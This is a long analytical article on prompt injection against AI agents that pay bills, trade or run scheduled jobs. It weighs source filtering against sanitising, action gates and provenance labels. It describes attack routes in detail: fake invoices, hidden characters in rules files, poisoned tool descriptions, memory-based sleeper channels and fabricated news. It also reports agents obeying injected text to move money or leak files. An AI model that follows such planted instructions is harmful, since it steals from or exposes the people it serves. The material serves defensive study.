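# Prompt injection against AI agents that move money or take irreversible actions, and the evidence for restricting their inputs by source

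## Agents that act on what they read, and two ways to protect them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending a payment, answering an email, editing a file or deleting a record. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if it is in the user's message, and indirect if it is in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an attachment. The danger is greatest when the agent can take consequential actions, meaning actions that move money, change records, or publish or disclose information, and that are hard or impossible to undo.

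Designers can protect such an agent in two broad ways. One is to clean or refuse incoming text whose content looks hostile. The other is to restrict text from unverified sources, either by keeping it away from the model or by preventing it from influencing the agent's actions. Which protects better depends a good deal on how the agent works.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" after Riley Goodside posted examples of text that overrode a translation prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in data the model will probably retrieve, instead of prompting the model directly.

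### From text to payment

The software around a language model builds the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools have returned so far. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes agent hijacking to this merging of trusted instructions with other data.

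The model's output is either an answer to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value for each of its parameters. For a bank transfer, the parameters are the payee's account, the amount and a reference. Ordinary software then executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in symbols. At step *t* the agent proposes a call *f_t(x_t)*, where *f_t* is a tool and *x_t* its parameter values, and the tool returns an output *o_t*. The next call depends on the user's request *r* and on all the outputs *o_1* to *o_t*. Outsiders write parts of those outputs, so they have some influence over the next call.

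Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent can read emails from suppliers, open invoices, look up supplier and bank records, and order transfers. An employee asks it to pay whatever is due. An attacker posing as the company's cleaning contractor has emailed a fake invoice, which contains an instruction for the agent to send the payment to an account the attacker controls. The instruction may be in type too faint for a person to notice.

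The agent lists the mail and opens the attachment, which adds the invoice's text to the model's input alongside the employee's request. Nothing in that input forces the model to treat the invoice as data and the request as an instruction, and models cannot reliably keep the two apart. If the model follows the attacker's text in the invoice, it proposes a transfer to the attacker's account. The software executes the transfer with the company's credentials, and the bank receives an order that is valid in every respect it can check. The attacker has not broken into any system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

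A less noticeable version of the same attack contains no instructions. The invoice looks ordinary but gives the thief's account number, so the agent pays the cleaning bill as the employee asked, and the money goes to the thief. Ma and colleagues call this value manipulation. It is closer to traditional invoice fraud than to prompt injection, but the money is still stolen, and a defence that looks only for instructions will not detect it.

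### How small a failure rate is small enough

If the agent only summarised the mail, a failure in one case out of fifty would be a nuisance, because the reader can throw a bad summary away. A transfer that the recipient has already moved on is another matter. The expected loss from a campaign of hostile messages is roughly

*n* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

where *n* is the number of hostile messages that the model reads, *p* the chance that any one of them works, *L* the sum at stake and, in this formula, *r* the share that the company later recovers. For reversible actions *r* is close to 1, and even a high *p* does little damage. For irreversible ones *r* is close to 0, and the whole burden falls on the other three.

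*p* is much lower for the best current models than for earlier ones. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results in which an attacker beat Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 model, with probability 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other company, the probability within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

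A 0.2% attack success rate may still be too high for an agent that pays bills. Suppose a thief emails a thousand hostile invoices, to one company or to many, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being paid. The probability that at least one is paid is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%, and the expected number of payments is two. If each payment is worth 20,000 euros, the thief earns 40 euros per email on average, far more than an email costs to send.

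The calculation above is only a guide, because real attempts are not independent. CAISI's staff ran five attacker goals 25 times each against an agent built on a model from October 2024, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80%. If the tries had been independent, it would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing when repeated. The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, says that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate against the same model was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

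The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as independent draws from the ones an attacker might build, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%. That is a good result for a browsing assistant, but it does little to show that an agent with authority over a bank account is safe.

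### Where each defence meets the invoice

A source filter is a rule outside the model that admits or removes text, before the model reads it, according to who wrote it or where it came from. For the bill-paying agent, the rule might admit only mail that verifiably comes from suppliers already on the books. The attacker's message would fail that test, so the model would never read the invoice, however cleverly it was worded. This lowers *n* in the formula, but the filter would also block a new supplier's first invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for developers, likewise suggests that an email assistant process only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends.

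Sanitising, the next step on the path, means removing or rewriting suspicious parts of a text before the model reads it, whoever wrote the text. A sanitiser that works would strip the passage addressed to the agent and leave the line items. A detector, which is a classifier or a model that judges whether a text contains an injection, inspects the same words at the same point, but when it finds an injection the system usually blocks the message or stops the agent. Both lower *p*, and both have to recognise the attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens that job to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The comparison fits the invoice with the wrong account number, because only someone who knows the contractor's real account can tell that the number is wrong.

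An action gate checks a transfer after the model proposes it and before the software executes it. It allows or refuses the transfer regardless of what the model has read. The gate might compare the payee's account with the one in the supplier's record, cap the amount, or hold the payment until an employee approves it. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects callers to fool its staff sometimes and has its software limit the refunds any one customer can receive. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) goes further and doesn't let the model set the critical parameter. In its example, the user's ID comes from the login. Applied to bills, the model would name the supplier and ordinary software would look up the account number. An injected passage could still cause a payment that isn't owed, but not to an account of the attacker's choosing.

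Provenance tracking, like a source filter, starts from the origin of a text, but it lets the model read the text and limits what the text can cause. The system labels each piece of material with its source and carries the label to everything derived from it, and a gate later checks the label. Under ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues built, the payee's account in a proposed transfer must match a value from a source that the rules for that task accept. An account number that appears only in the attacker's invoice fails this check. The agent can still read the invoice and tell the employee what the contractor supposedly charged for.

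A source filter loses the information in the excluded text but protects the model from everything in it, including a lie that would only have made a summary wrong. Provenance tracking keeps the information but depends on the labels surviving every step, which is difficult because one of the steps runs through the model. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor placed at the tools can record inputs and outputs, but not how the model turned untrusted text into a parameter.

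Sometimes the contractor really does change banks. The new account number then arrives through a channel that is untrusted under either filtering or labeling, but it still has to affect the payment. It therefore needs endorsement, which is the decision of a trusted person or process to let material from an untrusted source affect a consequential action. A clerk endorses the change by calling the contractor on a number already on file and then updating the record. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem in the field, because an attacker can deceive the human approver, and people who approve requests all day stop checking them.

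### What authentication proves

Filters and labels both depend on knowing who wrote a text, which the text itself can't establish because anyone can put the contractor's name at the foot of an email. An authenticated source is a sender or author whose identity has been verified by a mechanism outside the model, such as a cryptographic signature or an account permission. A valid signature shows that the message came from whoever holds the signing key and hasn't been altered since it was signed. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot forge an authenticated identity, though the attacker can still claim any identity in the message body or display name.

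An authenticated message can still be wrong or harmful. The contractor's bookkeeper may have mistyped the account number, or a thief who has taken over the bookkeeper's mailbox may send mail that passes every check. An honest bookkeeper may also forward a document that someone else has tampered with, so that the message is authentic but part of its content is not the sender's. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail here, in deciding which header, span of text or upstream agent a label should refer to. The same problem arises when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, since most systems treat the user's words as trusted.

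Verifying who sent a message doesn't establish what the sender is authorized to request. A cleaning contractor may bill for cleaning, but it has no authority to tell the agent to change the bank details of the company's landlord, even in a signed message. Ma and colleagues split the requirement into integrity, meaning that nobody can forge the origin, and authorization, meaning that the user has designated that origin for the purpose. A signed advertisement has integrity but not authorization, so a source filter that checks only identity will admit it. A useful filter also needs a list of permitted sources and, for payments, a record of what each source may request.

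### Measuring protection

Experiments on these defences report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place. Both figures are needed to judge a defence, because an agent that refuses every payment can't be tricked into sending money but can't make legitimate payments either.

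*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that much of the field uses to test both kinds of protection. It simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, the Slack messaging service, travel booking, and banking, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in total. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 240, 105, 140 and 144 combinations respectively, or 629 security cases. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal in that environment is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. This pairing closely resembles the cleaning invoice example. The injected text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it. Program code then checks the outcome in the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language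 model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark reports utility both without an attack and under attack, where the agent must finish the user's task without any hostile side effect. A few features of its design affect how well a score applies to an agent that pays bills. In many cases, the user's task only requires tools that read data while the attacker's goal requires tools that write it, so a defence can score well just by withholding the write tools. But in 17% of cases, including bill-paying, the tools required for the user's task are also enough for the attack. A low attack success rate can also come from a weak model that tries to follow the attacker's instructions but fails. The benchmark has grown, so scores from different years may not cover the same cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)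 counts over 900 combinations.

The most important thing to know about any score is who designed the attack. An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks on the October 2024 model using some of the workspace tasks, then tried them on others. The success rate rose to 81%, from 11% for the strongest attack already in the benchmark. Researchers use "adaptive" loosely, however. In the original AgentDojo experiments, the adaptive attacker only picked the best of four stock phrasings for each case. At the other extreme is an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such attackers as largely theoretical, and far stronger than anyone who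 can only send queries to a deployed agent. The thief with the cleaning invoice is somewhere in between, and may not even see how the agent replied.

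## The routes by which hostile text reaches an agent

The fake cleaning invoice came by email, but an injection can arrive in anything the model reads. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two members of NVIDIA's security staff, lists web data, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and outputs, memory from earlier sessions, messages from other agents, and the user's own input. These routes differ in who can write to them, how hard that is, and whether verifying the source would keep an attacker out.

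Where the text appears also affects whether the model follows it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same injections in 36 locations across simulated coding, office and tool-use tasks, and counted only the runs in which the agent had read them. An agent built on GPT-5.4 followed the injections 2.6 times as often when they were in a project's README or TODO file as when they were in a code or data file. Other models were more vulnerable in different locations. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injections in at most 2.6% of runs in any of the three settings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them in about two-thirds of the coding and office runs.

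The low success rates are for injections with fixed wording. GPT-5.4 followed these in only 0.3% of tool-use runs, but a small model that Guo and colleagues trained to write injections succeeded against it 33.3% of the time on 30 held-out test cases. Attackers can also often retry without alerting anyone. When GPT-5.4 read an injection and didn't follow it, it ignored the text about twice as often as it openly flagged or refused it.

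### The user's own turn

Only the user is supposed to write the instruction, so an outsider has to persuade the user to paste something in, such as a ready-made prompt from a forum. That takes more work than sending an email but is more likely to succeed. When Guo and colleagues put the injection at the end of the user's instruction, GPT-5.4 followed it every time for four of the seven coding attacks. One of the four attacks copied the computer's account file to a place where an attacker could collect it. The same text in the README worked in 17% of runs.

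Users can't always see what they are pasting. Lynch and Harang hid instructions in a rules file for Cursor, an AI code editor, using characters that don't show on the screen, so a person who opened the file saw one harmless line. Software can delete such characters without judging what they mean, so sanitising works against this trick. Authentication doesn't help, because the verified user did send the text. To separate the text by source, the interface would have to record which words the user typed and which they pasted, and treat the pasted words as if they came from a stranger.

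An attacker can also make text from another source look like the user's turn. The trained model's successful injection against GPT-5.4 imitated the marker that opens a user message, then repeated the user's real task. A source label stored outside the model would still be correct, because the wording of the injected text can't change it.

### Mail, documents and web pages

Anyone who knows an agent's email address can write to it at almost no cost. Lynch and Harang showed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that searches the user's mail and documents for answers. The attacker's email sits in the mailbox until an employee asks where to find payroll information. Copilot asks the employee to type their email address and password into the chat, then replies with a link to the attacker's lookalike site that contains both in its URL. A filter that admitted only verified, known senders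 would have kept the email out of the search.

Shared documents are harder to authenticate. Account permissions establish who may edit a file, but not who first wrote each line. One location Guo and colleagues tested was a column of user feedback in a shared spreadsheet. A coworker may own such a file while strangers write the entries, so a filter that checks only the owner would let the strangers' text through. The filter would need a record of who wrote each entry, and copying or exporting a file often loses that record.

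Anyone who can pay for hosting, or for an advertisement on someone else's site, can put text on a web page, and hostile pages already exist on the live web. A website's security certificate verifies the domain name, not the author of everything on the page. Guo and colleagues used an advertising block on a restaurant's website as one injection point, and a filter that had approved the restaurant would have admitted the advertisement too. A list of approved sites would still exclude most attackers, but an agent looking for a cheaper supplier mostly needs pages from sites that nobody has approved.

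### Outsiders' words inside trusted records and sites

A bank vouches for the amount, date and paying account of an incoming transfer, but the payer writes the payment reference. An attacker can therefore put text into a company's bank records by sending the smallest transfer the bank allows, and researchers have demonstrated this route. A filter that admits everything from the bank will pass the reference to the model. A field-by-field filter could admit the amount and withhold the reference unless the payer is a known customer.

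Sanitising works unusually well on payment references because they have a narrow purpose. Software can keep an invoice number in the expected format and delete everything else, without deciding whether the rest is hostile. An attacker could still enter the number of an invoice that someone else owes.

Public comments on trusted sites pose the same problem on a larger scale. On GitHub, where developers share code, anyone with a free account can report a problem in a public project. Lynch and Harang planted instructions in such a report. When a developer asks an agent to help resolve the reported problems, the agent reads the report and may download and run the attacker's program. In another version, the attacker proposes a change that adds a malicious package to the project, and the agent installs the package when the developer asks it to test the proposed changes.

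In both cases the site and the commenter's account are genuine, so a useful filter would have to check the account's role and admit, say, only the project's maintainers. That would block bug reports from strangers, which the agent may be there to handle. Models don't reliably make this distinction themselves. In the office tasks, GPT-5.4 relayed a phishing notice in 23% of runs when the notice appeared in a GitHub review comment, 17% when it appeared in a Slack message and 9% when it appeared on a team wiki page.

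### Tool descriptions and installed extensions

An agent chooses its tools by reading descriptions written by the tools' developers. The software adds these descriptions to the model's standing instructions, and the model never sees the tools' code. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that anyone can publish. An attacker who publishes a tool with an injection in its description mainly has to get people to install it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed injections in tool descriptions at least 97% of the time for five of seven coding attacks.

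*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit tool poisoning. In explicit poisoning, the tool's description contains commands, such as one to read a private key and pass it to the tool. Implicit poisoning uses only exaggerated claims, which lead the model to choose the attacker's tool over a better one, and the attacker may then collect a fee for each use. Detectors that look for commands miss these claims, and even an expert can't identify them without inspecting the code.

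One real example involves two tools that look up programming documentation. In one tool's description, the publisher praises its quality and strongly encourages the model to use it for any coding task, so the model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other tool. The tool would pass a check of its publisher's identity because nobody forged anything.

Ye and colleagues discard the developer's description of a tool and generate a new one from the tool's code. The code provides something to check the text against, which sanitising rarely has. The agents' task completion rate rose by 4.3% on average across 52 tools. An attacker can still put misleading names in the code, and over 15 rounds of such adaptive attacks the success rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4%, without climbing steadily.

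An installed browser extension may be able to make an agent act without writing any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Manifold Security's research into Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it doesn't check that the click is genuine. Another extension can forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happens silently if the user has switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. The fault is a failure to authenticate the user, so verifying the click should fix it.

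### Other agents' messages

A message from another agent may be influenced by whoever runs that agent or by anyone whose text it has read. Suppose a supplier's agent reads a hostile web page and repeats part of it in a reply to the bill-paying agent. The reply carries the supplier's valid signature, although the attacker only had to publish the web page. The Grok and Bankrbot thefts, in which one system acted on another's posts, show that messages between systems can enable theft.

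Authentication still keeps out unknown agents. Stopping hostile text that a known agent repeats would require a label that identifies the original web page as well as the supplier, and the supplier's system would have to record and pass on that information. Lynch and Harang's rule is "Once tainted, always untrusted", but a company can apply it only to the steps it can observe.

### Stored memory and sleeper channels

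Many agents save notes for later use. Memory poisoning means planting text or false records among those notes, and it takes no more effort than getting the text to the agent in the first place. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies a broader class of delayed attacks on agents that run continuously on the owner's computer. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant in which one process handles email, group chats, memory, scheduled jobs and system commands, all with the owner's authority.

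In a sleeper channel, untrusted text enters through one surface and persists in some form until a trigger later turns it into a consequential action, often through a different surface. The attacker does nothing between the text's entry and the trigger. The text may persist in long-term memory, a file, a scheduled job, or a skill, which is a reusable procedure that the agent has written for itself. The trigger can be an ordinary request from the owner, the agent's own routine, or a timer.

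Maloyan and Namiot trace one case through OpenClaw's code:

1. An attacker sends an email recommending a daily "health check" for the computer. The email includes a web address that the attacker controls.
2. The agent summarises the email in a memory note, and the address goes into the note.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the daily health check from that email.
4. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.
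5. The scheduler runs the job at the set time, with no attacker present and no further decision by the model.

Only the owner may create scheduled jobs in OpenClaw, and this check passes because the owner asked for one. The owner can see that the agent is using the scheduling tool, but not that the address came from a stranger's email. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider gets it to misuse its legitimate authority.

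OpenClaw marks outside content as untrusted and adds a warning for the model, but nothing outside the model checks that mark later. Maloyan and Namiot propose a provenance check that would do so. A source filter could also have stopped the attack on the first day by excluding the email. Once the agent has saved the note, a filter helps only if the note is still labeled with the email's sender.

The paper analyses code and leaves measuring attack success to a planned follow-up study, but it reports two small probes of an unnamed model. Given the warning, the saved note and the owner's request, the model created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These trials tested the model's response to a prepared prompt, not a complete attack on a running system. The case also requires the owner to have enabled scheduling and outgoing network access, which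 go beyond the paper's baseline configuration.

### Compromised accounts of trusted senders

Taking over a trusted account usually takes more effort than any other route, because the attacker has to steal someone's credentials or get past a login, but the reward can be correspondingly large. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

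A source filter would have admitted that post because it came from a news agency's real account. Sanitising would not have changed it, since it was an ordinary news sentence. Authentication still narrows the possible attackers from everyone who can post to those who can break into an approved account. For a payment or a trade, an action gate or a second, independent source has to guard against the remaining attackers.

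### False information without instructions

False information can steer an agent without giving it a command. Examples include a wrong account number on an ordinary-looking invoice, false prices, invented reviews and misleading news. Wang and Saxena put the cost of generating a fake news item at under a cent, and the attacker in their experiments can only post in public.

Researchers tested an agent that reads market data and news about a stock and decides whether to buy, sell or hold it. For 15 US stocks, they added one fabricated item to the agent's input and counted the attack as a success if the decision or the number of shares changed. The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024. Fabricated information changed its decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, and injected commands did so in 14% of 3,000. A quarter of the commands tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have.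 Excluding those, the rate for injected commands was 16%, still far below the rate for fabricated information.

Newer models also changed their decisions. GPT-5 did so in 45% of cases when Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest attacks on five stocks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune when the fabricated item was labeled as adversarial, but it changed its decision in 46% of trials when the same kind of item appeared as an ordinary headline. Wang and Saxena had selected these attacks for their strength against GPT-4o-mini, so the figures don't describe a typical fake headline. According to Wang and Saxena, the subtler misinformation in *AutoRedTrader* (2026) succeeded 26.67% of the time on Bitcoin data.

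A fake report's style could matter more than its claim. In a test on a single stock, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from a false report of a chief executive's arrest cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Genuine breaking news has those features too, so a sanitiser that stripped them from every item would also alter real reports. Wang and Saxena conclude that no defence can tell a fabricated report from a real one of the same form by content alone, and that it needs information about the report's origin or the state of the market. They say that their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets.

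This is the strongest argument so far for filtering by source, though an attacker who changes a trade does not necessarily profit from it. In a two-month replay of real prices with 10,000 dollars of the victim's money, sustained false good news left the victim 1,309 dollars better off on average than without the attack. False bad news cost the victim 309 dollars. To profit, the attacker would need their own capital to trade against the victim.

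*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that news steers trading agents so strongly. In its benchmark, a bad headline didn't make the agents sell, and removing the headlines didn't lower their earnings. The news came from one licensed feed, so the result doesn't show how the agents would respond to fabricated news. But it suggests that filtering out all unverified news might reduce some trading agents' earnings very little.

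*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how fake news affected trading agents' returns. Each agent started with 5,000 dollars and traded on replayed data for about 100 large US stocks from one October. An agent that chose its own tools gained 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with coordinated fake news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, gained 5.83% with fake news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but elsewhere they report a normal return of only 0.91%, so its apparent resistance is hard to interpret.

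Other *TradeTrap* attacks falsified data that an agent normally treats as reliable. A compromised tool server reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had each lost about 60% of their value, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on them. Inserting false trades into the agents' stored records cut the first agent's return from 7.81% to 1.88%. False reports of current holdings were worse for the fixed-step agent, which kept selling shares it didn't own and lost 61% of its money. The same attack raised the first agent's return to 9.83% by making it repeatedly buy one stock in a rising market. The study covers a single month and gives one result per condition without a margin of error. These attacks also require access to the operator's system, which someone who can only post online doesn't have.

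A seller can exploit a shopping agent without saying anything false. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with the agents of businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search tool worked perfectly. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from offering better quality. Verifying the seller's identity wouldn't correct this, because the seller and the offer are both genuine. The customer's software could instead collect several offers before showing any of them to the model.

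### The routes compared

The last two columns of this table are inferences from how each route works, not measured effects.

| Route | Who can write to it | Effect of a source filter | Effect of sanitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn, including pasted text | The user, and anyone who can persuade the user to paste something | Admits the text, because the user is verified | Removes invisible characters but misses plausible wording |
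| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Blocks strangers, including legitimate ones | Has to recognise the attack |
| Shared documents | Editors, and anyone who supplied the contents | Works only with a record of who wrote each entry | Has to recognise the attack |
| Web pages and search results | Site owners and advertisers | Blocks unapproved sites, including useful ones, but admits advertisements on approved sites | Removes hidden text but has to recognise visible attacks |
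| Free-text fields in trusted records | Anyone who can create a record, for example by sending a small payment | Fails if it trusts the whole record, but can work field by field | Works well if the field has a fixed format |
| Public comments on trusted sites | Anyone with a free account | Fails if it trusts the whole site, but works if it admits only chosen accounts | Has to recognise the attack |
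| Tool descriptions | Anyone who publishes a tool that users install | Blocks unknown publishers but admits exaggeration by known ones | Can remove commands but misses exaggeration, unless it checks the code |
| Clicks forged by an extension | The developer of any installed extension | Verifying the click stops the attack | None, because there is no text to clean |
| Other agents' messages | The other agent's operator, and anyone whose text that agent has read | Blocks unknown agents but admits hostile text that known agents repeat | Has to recognise the attack, possibly after rewording |
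| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent has saved | Works before saving, and afterwards only if the label survives | Has to recognise an attack that may look harmless when saved |
| Compromised accounts of trusted senders | Whoever controls the account | Admits the text | Can catch crude injections but not ordinary-looking requests |
| False information without instructions | Anyone who can publish or supply data | Blocks unverified sources but admits errors and lies from verified ones | Little, because there is no command to remove |

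## Theory: inspecting text compared with tracking its source

Sometimes the text of a message doesn't show whether it is hostile. If the cleaning contractor moves to a new bank, its honest invoice may look exactly like a fake one sent by a thief. A sanitiser or detector has to treat the two alike, and more computing power doesn't help, because the difference isn't in the text.

Most injections are easier to spot than that, because they contain a passage that a careful clerk would find out of place in an invoice. The theoretical question is whether software can always detect such a passage.

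### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form, for example in the surname box, and a carelessly written website pastes it into a query that the database then executes. Parameterised queries, rather than better detection of malicious queries, solved this problem. The programmer writes the query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure before anything goes into the blank. The database then treats whatever the attacker types as a surname, even if it spells out a command. Narisetty and colleagues find that detection also failed, and structural defences succeeded, against other attacks that confuse data with commands, such as cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a visitor has supplied.

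The fix depends on SQL's grammar, which lets the database distinguish commands from data in a query. Natural language has no grammar that does this. "Please transfer the balance to the account below" is ordinary wording on a legitimate invoice, and a thief would write the same thing. An agent that pays bills can't ignore every request in an invoice, because its job is to act on legitimate requests for payment.

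In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A language model predicts the next token, or piece of a word, from all the text it is given, without separating instructions from data. Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking outside text with tags, can make attacks harder, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He is more sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

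David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but he thinks they can't fully repair a language model. They should therefore assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use its tools directly, and limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

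This argument is about guarantees, so it can't be used to predict how often attacks will succeed. A model with no hard boundary between data and instructions may still resist nearly every attack, as the best models of 2026 do in some settings. Narisetty and colleagues also concede that filters and training offer no guarantee but may still stop many attacks, and experiments are needed to measure how many.

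### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast filter can reliably separate hostile text from harmless text before the model reads it. The paper studies people who try to get harmful answers out of a model, but a filter against injection into agents has the same task.

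The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can use them to shorten the calculation to a few steps. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square *r* over and over, *t* times in a row, and extra processors don't speed this up. The attack then goes as follows:

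1. The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted prompt together look like random bits.
2. The attacker has a simple language model write a harmless-looking prompt. Such a model normally picks its words partly at random, and the attacker supplies the bits from step 1 in place of the random numbers.
3. The target model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and follows it.

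A filter that has much less time than the puzzle takes can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The result depends on four assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must be much faster than the model. Harmless prompts must vary widely, because otherwise a filter could compare each prompt with a list of acceptable ones. Finally, the target model must carry out step 3. Ball and colleagues build a model specially to do this and admit that it may be contrived.

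The last assumption most limits what the theorem means in practice. The theorem establishes that such a model exists, not that any model on sale behaves like it, and it gives no attack success rate for a real filter. Ball and colleagues nonetheless conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. That follows if it means that no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. They argue that the result matters in practice by pointing to the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had looked equally artificial. This one precedent shows that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, but it doesn't show that this one will.

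The other assumptions can also fail in practice. A company can run a filter as powerful as the agent. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter would need to be trustworthy, and that the company might as well use it in place of the original model. Their reply is weaker for agents, because the filter and the agent do different jobs and may fail on different messages. However, Narisetty and colleagues note that a model used as a filter is also open to injection. Inputs can also vary too little to hide a prompt, as when a payment reference may hold only an eight-digit invoice number.

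Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, which is closer to sanitising. They borrow from watermarking, in which a model's developer hides an edit-resistant pattern in the model's output. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden prompt can survive any efficient sanitiser limited to those edits. The result may not apply to a sanitiser that changes the text more drastically, such as one that reduces an invoice to a supplier's name, an amount and a date.

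The proof does not apply to a source filter, because it assumes that the filter's only input is text. A rule that rejects mail from unknown senders does not need to distinguish the disguised prompt from an innocent one. The rule loses this advantage if the attacker can write from an accepted account.

### Biba's rule and the union of labels

Source labels draw on a theory that K. J. Biba described in 1977, which protects important data from improper changes by giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Narisetty and colleagues apply two of his rules to agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its level. Under these rules, an agent that has read text from an untrusted source may not make payments.

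The bill-paying agent starts work at the employee's level. When it opens an email from an unknown sender, it drops to that sender's level. An unknown sender may not order transfers from the company's account, so the agent no longer may either. The rule doesn't depend on whether the email contained an injection or whether the model followed it. David C recommends the same principle, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it processes. He credits the idea to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

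A single level loses a lot of information, however. Labels that name the sources say more, and they follow a simple rule, which Maloyan and Namiot take from D. E. Denning's 1976 work on information flow. If *L*(*b*) is the set of sources that have contributed to an item *b*, then anything made from several items carries all their sources:

*L*(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₖ)) = *L*(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*b*ₖ)

Here *f* can be any operation, including a summary or a decision by the model. For the cleaning invoice, the labels build up like this:

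| Item | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Original | {employee} |
| Supplier record | Original | {accounts department} |
| Emailed invoice | Original | {unknown sender} |
| Agent's summary of the invoice | Request and invoice | {employee, unknown sender} |
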